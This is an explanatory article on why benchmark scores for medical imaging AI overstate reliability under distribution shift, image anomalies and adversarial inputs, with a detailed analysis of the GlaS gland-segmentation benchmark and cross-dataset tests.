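# Why medical imaging AI that scores well on benchmarks can fail on unfamiliar, faulty and adversarial images

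## What does a benchmark score measure, and what can it not show?

Medical imaging AI is software that takes an image of the body, such as an X-ray, a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan or a microscope image of tissue, and produces a diagnosis or an outline of a structure in the image. Most current systems are neural networks that developers train on images labelled by experts. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reports that by March 2025 the United States Food and Drug Administration had listed 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices that met its premarket requirements. The paper also cites an analysis of 100 commercial radiology products that found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them.

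Researchers usually compare medical imaging models on a benchmark, which is a fixed public dataset with reference answers and a scoring rule. One example is GlaS, a collection of microscope images in which models have to outline glands. The test images normally come from the same source as the training images. Hospitals have other scanners and other patients, some of their images are faulty, and someone may alter an image on purpose. Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, describe a "persistent gap between controlled performance and clinical reliability" in tumour imaging. Part of that gap arises because a benchmark score estimates how well a model performs on images like those in the benchmark.

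### Tasks, data and metrics

Most of the work discussed here concerns two tasks, classification and segmentation. In classification, the model assigns a label to a whole image, such as "melanoma" or "benign". In segmentation, it marks which pixels belong to a structure such as a gland or a tumour. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) treats both as the problem of predicting an annotation Y from an image X.

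Developers split their labelled data into a training set for fitting the model's parameters, a validation set for monitoring progress and catching overfitting, and a test set for scoring the model after training ends. Testing on data split this way is called internal validation. External validation uses data from an institution that supplied no training data. Castro and colleagues warn that even internal validation scores can become inaccurate, because teams reuse the same test set over many development cycles and information about it leaks into their choices. After deployment, scores are hard to compute because new images arrive without reference answers.

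For a classifier that separates diseased from healthy cases, sensitivity is the share of diseased cases it calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it calls negative. The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, so both measures depend on the threshold chosen for calling a case positive. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

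AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration. When a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8 have the disease. If a developer halved all of that model's probabilities, its AUC would stay the same but its stated risks would be badly wrong. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues note in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) that even perfect discrimination between classes does not imply good calibration.

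The usual measure for segmentation is the Dice score, which compares the predicted region A with the reference region B:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The Dice score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions). *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations on choosing such measures, lists "F1 score" as another name for it. Reinke and colleagues show that two predictions with very different boundaries can have the same Dice score, and that large structures can dominate the score when small ones are also present. Suppose a scan contains one tumour of 1,000 pixels and two of 10 pixels each. A model that outlines the large tumour perfectly but misses both small ones scores 2 × 1,000 / (1,020 + 1,000), or 0.99, even though it has failed a doctor who is watching for new lesions.

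### Three errors, of which the benchmark estimates one

Write f for the model, x for an image and y for its reference answer. Let the loss ℓ(f(x), y) be 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. Benchmark images and their answers follow some probability distribution P, and the hospital's follow another, Q. The benchmark error, the deployment error and the worst-case error are then

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

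$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

In the last line, δ is a change to the pixels and ε is the maximum size of that change. The model counts as wrong on an image if any change within that limit makes it wrong.

A test score estimates a model's error on the benchmark's image distribution, P, by averaging over a finite sample. Larger test sets make the estimate more precise. With 1,000 independent images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about one percentage point. But adding more images from P improves only the estimate of the model's error on P.

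A low benchmark error does not limit how high the error can be in deployment. Suppose that every image from a certain hospital has a contrast profile that no benchmark image has. One two-class model classifies all of that hospital's images correctly, and a second is identical except that it gives the opposite answer whenever the contrast profile appears. The two models have the same benchmark score, but the second is wrong on every image from that hospital. Castro and colleagues conclude more generally that where nothing constrains the difference between training and test data, performance "can be arbitrarily poor".

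Learning theory makes the missing assumptions explicit. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, begin with a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007:

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + d_1(P_X, Q_X) + \min\{\mathbb{E}_{P}|f_P - f_Q|,\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}|f_P - f_Q|\}$$

Here d₁ measures how far apart the two distributions of images are, and the final term measures how much the correct labelling rules, f_P and f_Q, disagree. A benchmark score gives only R_P. The distance d₁ runs from 0 to 2, and it equals 2 when the benchmark images and the hospital images do not overlap. In that case the theorem's upper limit on the error rate is at least 2, which every model satisfies because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

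A later version of the theorem replaces d₁ with a distance that researchers can estimate from unlabelled images, essentially by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart. It also adds a term λ, the lowest combined error that any single model in the class can achieve on both collections. Estimating λ requires labels from the hospital. Redko and colleagues stress that bringing the two collections closer together may not be enough if no model in the class does well on both. These are upper bounds, and often loose ones, so a large distance removes the guarantee but does not prove that the model will fail.

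The worst-case error can also be close to its maximum while the benchmark error is close to zero. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove this for an artificial two-class problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. One feature of each input agrees with the label 95% of the time. Each of a large number d of other features carries a faint signal of size η plus random noise with standard deviation 1. A classifier that averages the faint features is right more than 99% of the time once η reaches 3/√d, because averaging cancels most of the noise but keeps the signal. With 10,000 faint features, an η of 0.03 is enough. An adversary who then shifts every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class reverses the average signal, and accuracy drops below 1%. In this problem, any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy against such an adversary. A classifier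 that uses only the one strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the adversary.

In the example above, accuracy stays above 99% under random noise of the same size, because random shifts of up to 0.06 cancel out in the average just as the original noise does. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) defines a separate noise-robust loss, the average error under random changes within the limit ε. Adding random noise to test images therefore does not measure the worst case.

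Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write worst-case error as the sum of ordinary error and boundary error, the probability that the model classifies an input correctly but the input lies within ε of its decision boundary. A test on unaltered images does not measure boundary error. They also construct a case with an ordinary error of 0% and a worst-case error of 100%, in which the true label alternates at intervals of ε, so a shifted input really does belong to the other class. A tumour does not disappear because some pixels changed imperceptibly, so the example from Tsipras and colleagues is closer to the medical problem. Both examples are mathematical constructions. They prove that a model with a good score can fail this way, but experiments are needed to find out how often medical models do.

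A guarantee against small pixel changes does not carry over to a new hospital. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may assume a threat model that natural distribution shift need not satisfy. If the hospital's images were benchmark images changed by no more than ε, the limit the guarantee covers, the error rate there could not exceed the worst-case error rate for such changes, but a new scanner usually changes images by far more than ε.

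### How hospital data differ from benchmark data

Any difference between P and Q is called a distribution shift. To sort these shifts by cause, Castro and colleagues introduce a third variable, Z, for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image X records imperfectly.

| Shift | What changes | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | How the image records the anatomy, $P(X \mid Z)$ | A model trained on scans from a 3-tesla research MRI machine receives scans from a 1.5-tesla clinical one |
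| Population | The anatomy of the patients, $P(Z)$ | A model trained mostly on older people's brains receives younger ones |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is, $P(Y)$ | A model developed on equal numbers of cancer patients and healthy people goes into screening |
| Annotation | The label that experts give to the same image, $P(Y \mid X)$ | Senior radiologists labelled the training scans, and trainees label those at the new site |

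They add a fifth type, manifestation shift, in which the disease itself looks different in the new patients' anatomy. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the broader term "conditional shift" for any change in how a disease appears, whether a scanner or a demographic difference produced it. The finer division is more useful in practice because the remedies differ. A team can often correct for a scanner by aligning images and normalising their intensity. It cannot correct for manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed, and for annotation shift it may have to relabel part of the data.

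Acquisition covers more than the make of the scanner. *RadEdit* (2023), a study that stress-tests medical vision models with edited images, includes resolution, contrast, the patient's position and markings on the image under acquisition. For computed tomography (CT), Missaoui and colleagues list tube voltage and current, slice thickness and the software that reconstructs the image. They report that measurements of brightness and texture are especially sensitive to such settings, while measurements of shape are generally more stable.

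Real shifts usually involve several changes at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes a skin-disease model trained on images from clinics in the United States and tested on images from Australia and New Zealand. The two collections differed in cameras, patients, disease frequency and season. A drop in accuracy between two such collections does not show which difference caused it.

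Prevalence shift can make a benchmark score misleading even when the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients, half of whom have the disease, it correctly flags 450 of the 500 who are ill and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 who are healthy, so 90% of its positive results are correct. If 5% of the patients have the disease, it correctly flags 45 of the 50 who are ill and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 who are healthy, so only 45 of its 140 positive results, or about 32%, are correct. Overall accuracy is 90% in both settings, so a doctor who looked only at accuracy would notice no change.

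Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of changing class frequencies on 30 medical classification tasks, including X-ray, MRI, endoscopy and microscopy. They tested each model on a set with equal class sizes and then on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration generally worsened as the imbalance grew, and decision thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best. Accuracy differed from its development value by up to 0.18, and by up to 0.41 after the team re-calibrated the models for the new class frequencies. These absolute differences include gains as well as losses, but they show that the development score was a poor forecast of accuracy.

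AUC does not depend on prevalence, so it did not reveal the problem. The problem is also easy to overlook in publications. Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 research papers using the same datasets explicitly mentioned re-calibration.

### Difficult inputs and the average

Shifts affect whole collections of images, but a model can also fail on a single image. Guan and colleagues distinguish soft failure, a gradual loss of performance as data change, from hard failure, in which one irregular input causes a sudden and possibly confident error. They define a data anomaly as an input that can occur in the new setting but lies outside the range of the training data, and they include adversarial inputs. Adversarial inputs are worth treating separately because somebody selects them for the harm they do, so their frequency in past data is a poor guide to how often they will appear.

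A sharp brain scan from an unfamiliar MRI machine is a shifted input. Nothing is wrong with the scan, and a radiologist would read it easily. A chest X-ray blurred by the patient's movement is an anomalous input. An adversarial input is an image that someone has altered to mislead the model, such as a melanoma photograph with pixel changes too slight for the eye to notice that make the model answer "benign". The term "out-of-distribution" covers both mild cases, such as the scan from the unfamiliar machine, and extreme ones, such as a picture of the wrong body part.

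Rare inputs have very little effect on an average. Suppose 1% of a hospital's images are anomalous and a model is right on 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 95% if it did equally well on the anomalies and 94.05% if it got them all wrong. Complete failure on 1% of inputs can never lower accuracy by more than one percentage point, a gap that could easily separate neighbouring models in a ranking. In a hospital that takes 100,000 images a year, that failure would mean 1,000 wrong results a year.

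A benchmark score may not fall by even that one point. A test set of 100 images drawn at random from this hospital would contain no anomalous images about 37% of the time, and benchmark images are rarely drawn at random. Castro and colleagues list quality control, in which curators discard scans with noise, poor contrast or artefacts, as one way a dataset comes to differ from the population it should represent. If curators have removed every faulty image, a model that would fail on all of them loses no points.

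## What did the GlaS gland-segmentation benchmark test?

The GlaS (Gland Segmentation) dataset consists of 165 microscope images of colon tissue in which a pathologist has outlined every gland. Researchers at the University of Warwick, a Coventry hospital and Eindhoven University of Technology released it for a competition in 2015, and developers still report new scores on it. The organisers published how they chose, cut up and divided the images, so readers can work out what a high score covers.

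### Glands and cancer grading

The lining of the colon dips into the tissue beneath it to form millions of small finger-shaped tubes called glands, or crypts. *Gland Segmentation in Colon Histology Images* (Sirinukunwattana, Pluim and colleagues, 2016), the organisers' account of the competition, explains that these glands absorb water and nutrients, secrete protective mucus and shelter the cells that renew the lining. Pathologists examine them in thin slices of tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H and E), routine dyes that colour nuclei blue-purple and other tissue pink. In cross-section, a healthy gland looks like a ring of cells around a pale hollow called the lumen.

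Adenocarcinoma, the most common colon cancer, begins in the glands and can deform them badly. Pathologists grade how aggressive the tumour is, partly by the shape of its glands and how far it still forms them. The grade informs prognosis and treatment, but pathologists often disagree with one another about it, and sometimes with their own earlier reading. Software that outlined every gland could measure size and shape consistently. Outlining them by hand takes too long because one slide can contain several thousand.

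### From 16 slides to 165 images

The organisers started with 16 tissue sections, each from a different patient. All the tumours were at stage T3 or T4, which means they had grown into or through the outer lining of the bowel wall, so the dataset contains no early cancers. One scanner, a Zeiss MIRAX MIDI, digitised every section. The organisers then chose 52 visual fields to include as much variety in tissue structure as possible. One pathologist graded each field as benign or malignant and drew the boundary of every gland in it. Even the benign fields came from people with colon cancer. The organisers then cut the fields into 165 non-overlapping images.

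| Part | Benign images | Malignant images | What the competing teams received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 37 | 48 | Images and outlines, from April 2015 |
| Test Part A | 33 | 27 | Images only, with a month to return results |
| Test Part B | 4 | 16 | Images only, with 45 minutes on the day of the event |

The organisers divided the data by visual field rather than by patient. Pieces of one field never appear in both the training and the test data, but Sirinukunwattana and colleagues state that different fields from the same slide can appear in different parts of the dataset.

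This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test images reaches a model during training. The laboratory processed the 16 sections on different occasions, so each slide has its own shade of stain. Each patient's tumour also has its own pattern of growth. A model tested on one field of a slide may already have been trained on the same patient's colours and tissue from another field. If each slide supplied three fields and half of all fields were randomly assigned to the training set, a test field would have about a 75% chance of sharing its slide with at least one training field. A GlaS score therefore mostly estimates how well a model outlines glands in new areas of familiar slides. The score for new patients could be lower, even at the same hospital and with the same scanner.

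### How the organisers scored an outline

The organisers used three measures that treat each gland as a separate object. The first is an F1 score for detection. An outlined object counts as a true positive if it covers at least half of the reference gland it matches, and as a false positive otherwise. The remaining reference glands are false negatives.

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

This measure counts glands and gives each one equal weight regardless of size, unlike the pixel-level Dice score, which is also called F1.

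The second measure, object-level Dice, compares each gland with the outline that overlaps it most and then averages the results by area:

$$\text{Dice}_{\text{obj}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i \gamma_i\,\text{Dice}(G_i, S_*(G_i)) + \sum_j \sigma_j\,\text{Dice}(G_*(S_j), S_j)\right]$$

Here G_i is a reference gland, and S_*(G_i) is the model's object that overlaps it most. The weight γ_i is the gland's share of the total reference gland area. The second sum pairs each of the model's objects, S_j, with the reference gland that overlaps it most, and weights the object by its share of the total area of the model's objects.

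In an image with two glands, of 900 and 100 pixels, a model might outline the large one perfectly and miss the small one. The first sum is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The second sum is 1, because the only object the model drew matches its gland perfectly. The object-level Dice is their average, 0.95. If the model instead outlines the small gland perfectly and misses the large one, the first sum falls to 0.1 and the average to 0.55. F1 is 0.67 in both cases, because the model found one of the two glands.

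| Reference glands | Mistake | Pixel Dice | Object-level Dice | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 pixels | Misses the small gland | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 900 and 100 pixels | Misses the large gland | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 600 and 400 pixels | Marks every gland pixel correctly but joins the two glands into one object | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The last row shows why the organisers did not rely on pixel accuracy. A model can label every pixel correctly and still fail to separate neighbouring glands, in which case a pathologist could not use its output to measure each gland's shape.

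The third measure, the object-level Hausdorff distance, compares outlines, and lower values are better. For one gland, it is the greatest distance from any point on either the model's outline or the reference outline to the nearest point on the other, so a single stray spur can make it large. The organisers averaged it over glands with the same area weights. If the model missed a gland altogether, they measured the distance to the nearest object it had drawn elsewhere in the image.

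To choose a winner, the organizers ranked the entries on three measures in each of the two test parts and added up the six ranks. Part B therefore counted for half of the result, although it held only a quarter of the test images.

### Results on Part A and Part B

Of the 110 teams that registered, 13 submitted results in time. Sirinukunwattana and colleagues published detailed scores for ten entries, listed here in order of final rank.

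| Entry | F1, Part A | F1, Part B | Object-level Dice, Part A | Object-level Dice, Part B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUMedVision2 | 0.912 | 0.716 | 0.897 | 0.781 |
| ExB1 | 0.891 | 0.703 | 0.882 | 0.786 |
| ExB3 | 0.896 | 0.719 | 0.886 | 0.765 |
| Freiburg2 | 0.870 | 0.695 | 0.876 | 0.786 |
| CUMedVision1 | 0.868 | 0.769 | 0.867 | 0.800 |
| ExB2 | 0.892 | 0.686 | 0.884 | 0.754 |
| Freiburg1 | 0.834 | 0.605 | 0.875 | 0.783 |
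| CVML | 0.652 | 0.541 | 0.644 | 0.654 |
| LIB | 0.777 | 0.306 | 0.781 | 0.617 |
| vision4GlaS | 0.635 | 0.527 | 0.737 | 0.610 |

The winner, CUMedVision2 from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, scored 0.196 lower in F1 on Part B than on Part A. Its Hausdorff distance rose from 45 to 160 pixels (about 28 to 99 micrometres). All ten entries had lower F1 scores on Part B, by between 0.099 and 0.471, and all except CVML had lower object-level Dice scores. CUMedVision1, an earlier version of the winner that did not learn gland contours separately, rose from sixth by F1 on Part A to first on Part B.

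The most likely causes of the fall in scores are the mix of cases and the small number of images, not a new scanner, because one scanner produced all the images. Malignant images make up 45% of Part A and 80% of Part B, and malignant glands have irregular, poorly defined boundaries. The change in the entries' ranking fits this explanation, because when the organisers merged the two parts and ranked the entries separately by grade, CUMedVision1 came seventh of ten on benign images and third on malignant ones.

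A rough calculation suggests that case mix is not the whole explanation. Suppose the winner had one F1 for benign images, b, and another for malignant images, m, and that these were the same in both parts. If every image counted equally, then

$$0.55b + 0.45m = 0.912 \qquad 0.20b + 0.80m = 0.716$$

The solution is b = 1.16 and m = 0.60, which is impossible because F1 cannot exceed 1. The calculation is only approximate, since the real F1 pools glands instead of averaging images, but it suggests that the malignant images in Part B were harder than those in Part A. The 16 malignant images in Part B represent only about five fields, at roughly three images per field, so one or two difficult fields could have lowered the score considerably. The teams also had a month to adjust their methods with access to the Part A images, which may have widened the gap.

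The organisers examined the outlines and found several recurring errors. The open interior of the bowel appears as a large white area, which some methods mistook for the hollow centre of a gland. Connective tissue in the submucosa, the layer beneath the lining, also resembles the inside of a gland because it is pale and has few nuclei. Where the haematoxylin stain was strong, ordinary tissue with densely packed nuclei looked like malignant gland tissue. Methods also missed small glands, which blended into their surroundings. These errors all occurred in tissue the organisers had selected for the dataset, before anyone tested the methods on damaged slides or slides from a different laboratory.

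Sirinukunwattana and colleagues acknowledged that they could not measure how much pathologists would differ, because only one expert drew the outlines, or test the effect of changing scanners, because they used only one. They expected the best algorithms to do well in practice, but called them "not ready for deployment into clinic in their present form". They wrote that the algorithms would first need large-scale validation, with data from several centres and outlines from several pathologists.

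### What 16 patients can rule out

The number of patients limits what any GlaS score can show, however good the model. Consider some feature that would confuse a model, such as a rare growth pattern, an unusual stain or a fold in the tissue. If a fraction p of patients have the feature, the probability that none of 16 randomly chosen patients has it is (1 − p)^16. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

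$$(1-p)^{16} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 0.17$$

So a feature absent from all 16 slides could still occur in about 17% of patients. A feature that 10% of patients have would be missing from the whole dataset about 19% of the time.

This formula applies to patients rather than images, because about ten of the 165 images come from each patient and so the images are not independent. Using 165 would wrongly lower the bound to 1.8%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 patients. Some developers now train on both GlaS and a later collection called CRAG, as in *Colon cancer survival prediction from gland shapes within histology slides*. CRAG has slides from 38 patients, which gives a bound of about 8%.

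The calculation also assumes that the GlaS patients were a random sample of people with colon cancer, but all of them had T3 or T4 tumours. The dataset therefore gives no bound for features found only in earlier disease.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Models have improved on GlaS since 2015, most of all on Part B. *Cross-Scale Guidance Integration Transformer for Instance Segmentation in Pathology Images* (Kuo, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven methods on the official test parts. IAD, a diffusion model from 2023, did best, ahead of the paper's own method. *Gland Segmentation Using SAM with Cancer Grade as a Prompt* (Zhu and Raza, 2025) adapted the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, and gave it a heat map from a second network trained to tell benign from malignant images. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Histopathology Segmentation for Resource-Constrained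 Healthcare Systems* (Mahmood, Im and colleagues, 2026) introduced a very small network, with 243,226 parameters, for hospitals with little computing power.

| Model | F1, Part A | F1, Part B | Object-level Dice, Part A | Object-level Dice, Part B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 winner | 0.912 | 0.716 | 0.897 | 0.781 |
| IAD, as listed by Kuo and colleagues | 0.941 | 0.893 | 0.939 | 0.889 |
| Zhu and Raza | 0.929 | 0.841 | 0.921 | 0.881 |
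| Kuo and colleagues | 0.919 | 0.820 | 0.920 | 0.851 |
| Mahmood and colleagues | 0.858 | 0.702 | 0.912 | 0.794 |

All these models still do worse on Part B, though for IAD the gap in F1 is only 0.048. Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the test images. In 2015 the organisers kept the test outlines secret, but researchers now score their own models. The benchmark is also more than ten years old, so Castro and colleagues' warning about reused test sets applies to it.

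Many recent papers lead with the pixel-level Dice score, which is higher than the object-level score and can stay high even when separate glands are merged. Mahmood and colleagues' network has a pixel Dice of 93.39%, yet its F1 is below the 2015 winner's on both parts, and six of the ten published 2015 entries beat it on Part A. Its boundaries are closer to the reference than those of any of the ten, so its weakness is in detecting and separating glands. *SAGE* (2025), which also uses the official test parts, reports a pixel Dice of 92.78% on Part A and 91.42% on Part B, but an object-level Dice of only 73.49% and 66.67%. These object-level figures are averages over images, while the 2015 organisers pooled all glands, so they are not directly comparable with the 2015 results.

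*CATFA-Net* (2026) reports the highest pixel Dice among these recent papers, 94.48%. This is an average over ten training runs on the official split, using the version of the model with the best validation score from each run. However, the paper's description of GlaS lists only a training set and a test set. If the validation images came from the test set, the result is too optimistic. *Segment Anything in Pathology Images with Natural Language* (2025) reports 93.7%, with an interval from 92.4% to 94.7%, for a model whose developers count GlaS among their internal datasets. The scores from *CATFA-Net*, Mahmood and colleagues, and *HT-Net* (93.04%, reported in October 2026) all lie inside that interval, so differences of this size do not establish which model is best.

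The scores for older models vary even more from paper to paper. *CATFA-Net* reports a pixel Dice of 82.26% for U-Net, the network behind the two Freiburg entries of 2015, while the comparison by Mahmood and colleagues gives 86.34%. *HT-Net* reports a gain of 0.85 points over U-Net, which implies a U-Net score of about 92.2%. This ten-point spread for one architecture is far larger than the gaps between the current leaders, so training choices and test procedures must account for much of the apparent difference between models in the rankings.

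Some teams also change the split. Fu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Prototype Alignment for Semi-supervised Pathology Image Segmentation*, used 148 images for training and 17 for testing, and report a mean Dice of 92.44%. If they assigned images at random, and each visual field had been cut into three, about 99% of test images would have a neighbour from the same field in the training set. The training and test images would then be more closely related than in the original split. *GR-FM* (2026) merges the official sets and redivides them into 33 training and 132 test images. Training on so few images makes the task harder, but a random division would still put neighbouring pieces of tissue in different sets, and the scores cannot be compared with those on Parts A and B.

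Some later papers also describe the dataset inaccurately. *Weakly Supervised Gland Segmentation Based on Hierarchical Attention Fusion*, from September 2025, calls the 165 images "whole-slide images", although they are small crops from 16 slides. *SmartHisto*, published a year later, gives the number of images as 167. Like several other papers, it repeats the organisers' remark that stain and tissue structure vary greatly between patients.

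Mahmood and colleagues go further and call GlaS a "particularly stringent benchmark" of whether models generalise across varying conditions, because patients vary and each section was processed separately. That variation is real, but the official split allows a model to train on the same slides it is later tested on. They also attribute some of their model's errors to differences between "GlaS scanners", although by their own description there was only one scanner. They plan a future evaluation on large multi-centre datasets, which the organisers had called for in 2016.

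## How do gland and tumour segmentation models perform on other hospitals, organs and scanners?

In published tests, the Dice scores of gland segmentation models have fallen by up to about eight points out of 100 on a dataset closely related to their training data, and some have fallen by far more on tissue from another laboratory or organ. Part of the measured loss comes from differences in what counts as a gland, and would appear even if a model marked the tissue perfectly.

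### Between GlaS and CRAG

The closest external test for a GlaS model is CRAG (Colorectal Adenocarcinoma Gland), a set of 213 images from 38 slides of colon tissue. The University of Warwick, which helped create GlaS, also distributes CRAG, so the two datasets are probably more alike than datasets from unrelated hospitals would be.

In *Enhancing Medical Imaging Segmentation with GB-SAM*, Villanueva-Miranda, Rong and colleagues (2024) trained a U-Net and GB-SAM on CRAG and tested each on both datasets. GB-SAM is a version of the Segment Anything Model that takes a small box around a gland as a prompt. The table gives the models' Dice scores against pixel-level reference outlines.

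| Test images | U-Net | GB-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CRAG, 40 test images | 0.937 | 0.900 |
| GlaS, 37 benign test images | 0.878 | 0.901 |
| GlaS, 43 malignant test images | 0.831 | 0.871 |

Weighted by the number of images, the U-Net's GlaS score is 0.853, which is 0.084 lower than its CRAG score. Training it on only a quarter of the CRAG images lowered its CRAG score by about as much, to 0.857. GB-SAM's score fell by only 0.015 from CRAG to GlaS, so it outperformed the U-Net on GlaS despite scoring lower on CRAG.

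GB-SAM's advantage may come from its prompts. Villanueva-Miranda and colleagues describe the boxes as derived from the reference outlines. If that was also true of the test images, GB-SAM was told where each gland was, while the U-Net had to find it. A round gland fills π/4, or 79%, of the tightest box around it, so a model that simply filled in every such box would have a Dice score of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.785}{0.785 + 1} = 0.88$$

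GB-SAM scored 0.885 overall on GlaS. The U-Net also did better than GB-SAM on both benign and malignant images by mean average precision, which measures how well a model detects and outlines separate objects.

The U-Net was not trained on any GlaS images, but its score of 0.853 falls within the range of about 0.79 to 0.92 that papers report for U-Nets trained on GlaS.

A test in the opposite direction found no drop in performance. In *Morphology-inspired Unsupervised Gland Segmentation via Selective Semantic Grouping*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model called MSSG on GlaS images without using any gland outlines. Their method relies on the fact that a gland has a dark border around a paler interior. It sorts the pixels of each image into five groups, takes the darkest group as the border and fills in whatever the border encloses. These rough masks serve as training labels for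 a segmentation network, and further steps recover parts of glands that the masks missed.

MSSG had a Dice score of 77.1% on GlaS and, without retraining, 77.3% on CRAG, although CRAG has more irregular malignant glands. Three rival unsupervised methods in the same comparison also scored within 1.3 points of their GlaS results on CRAG. If they too were trained only on GlaS, the similarity of the two datasets is a likelier explanation for the steady scores than MSSG's anatomy-based rule. MSSG's score also had less room to fall, since a supervised U-Net trained on CRAG reached 84.4% there.

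### Slides from other hospitals

Bokhorst, Nagtegaal and colleagues (2021), in *Automated risk classification of colon biopsies based on semantic segmentation*, developed four U-Nets on 52 slides from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. The models differed only in the loss function used in training, and each assigned every pixel to one of 14 classes, such as normal gland, tumour, muscle or fat. The researchers tested them on 27 slides, ten from Radboud and 17 from four other centres (three Dutch, one German). A pathologist and two trained analysts had annotated regions of these slides pixel by pixel.

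The models' Dice scores averaged between 0.69 and 0.72 over the 14 classes, and the overall scores at each centre were in line with that average. At one external centre, however, the score for submucosal stroma, the connective tissue beneath the colon's lining, dropped from 0.54 to 0.28. That centre's slides had very dark H and E staining, which Bokhorst and colleagues suggest could have harmed performance.

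The 0.54 that the paper calls an average "overall" is almost certainly the average for submucosal stroma alone, because the four models scored 0.50, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.54 on that tissue across the whole test set, a mean of 0.54. So the models already scored low on this tissue, and at one centre they scored about half as much. Each external centre supplied only three to five slides, so the result shows that models can fail severely on one tissue while the overall score looks normal, but not how common such failures are.

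The same study applied one of the models to biopsies from 1,054 patients at a hospital in Catania, Italy. Nobody had outlined the tissue in these biopsies, so the study could not measure segmentation accuracy directly. Instead, a second model used the segmentations to predict each patient's diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.87 for high-grade dysplasia or tumour. This is indirect evidence of accurate segmentation, because the second model had trained on other patients from Catania and could have learned to compensate for consistent segmentation errors. Pathologists helped to examine the second model's mistakes and traced roughly 40% to faulty segmentation. In some overstained biopsies, the segmentation model had labelled dark areas as tumour.

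### Different definitions of a gland

The outlines in GlaS and CRAG include the lumen, the hollow centre of the gland, but Bokhorst and colleagues trained their models to label the cells of the gland and treat the lumen as background. They therefore scored the models on these two public datasets twice, once against the original outlines and once after relabelling the near-white pixels inside glands as background.

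| Dataset and scoring | Cross-entropy loss | Focal loss | Bi-tempered loss | Lovász-softmax loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, lumen included | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| CRAG, lumen removed | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| GlaS, lumen included | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| GlaS, lumen removed | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The same models scored 0.08 to 0.15 higher on CRAG in the second scoring. Their first scores were lower because of a disagreement about where a gland ends, but a developer who saw only those scores would have blamed the models.

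The same problem affects a test of a Japanese dataset, SegPath. Komura, Onoyama and colleagues built SegPath without asking pathologists to draw outlines (*Restaining-based annotation for cancer histology segmentation to overcome annotation-related limitations among pathologists*, 2023). They scanned H and E slides from the University of Tokyo Hospital, washed out the dyes and stained the same tissue again with fluorescent antibodies. One antibody binds to cytokeratin, a protein in the epithelial cells that line glands and other surfaces. The computer labelled tissue as epithelium wherever it glowed brightly enough.

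Komura and colleagues trained epithelium models on 21,912 image patches from 341 patients, covering 16 types of tissue, and applied a combination of these models to all 165 GlaS images. Their only adjustment was to rescale the images, because the GlaS scanner recorded less detail. The mean Dice score was 0.681, with a spread of 0.169, compared with more than 0.9 for recent models trained on GlaS. They present the result as evidence that their dataset generalises. The models did recognise much of the gland tissue on slides from another country and scanner, but they scored far below the models trained on GlaS.

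Some of that gap may come from the lumen, which contains no epithelial cells. Suppose the lumen makes up a fraction h of a gland's area. A model that marks all of the epithelium perfectly and none of the lumen has a Dice score of

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2(1-h)}{(1-h)+1} = \frac{2(1-h)}{2-h}$$

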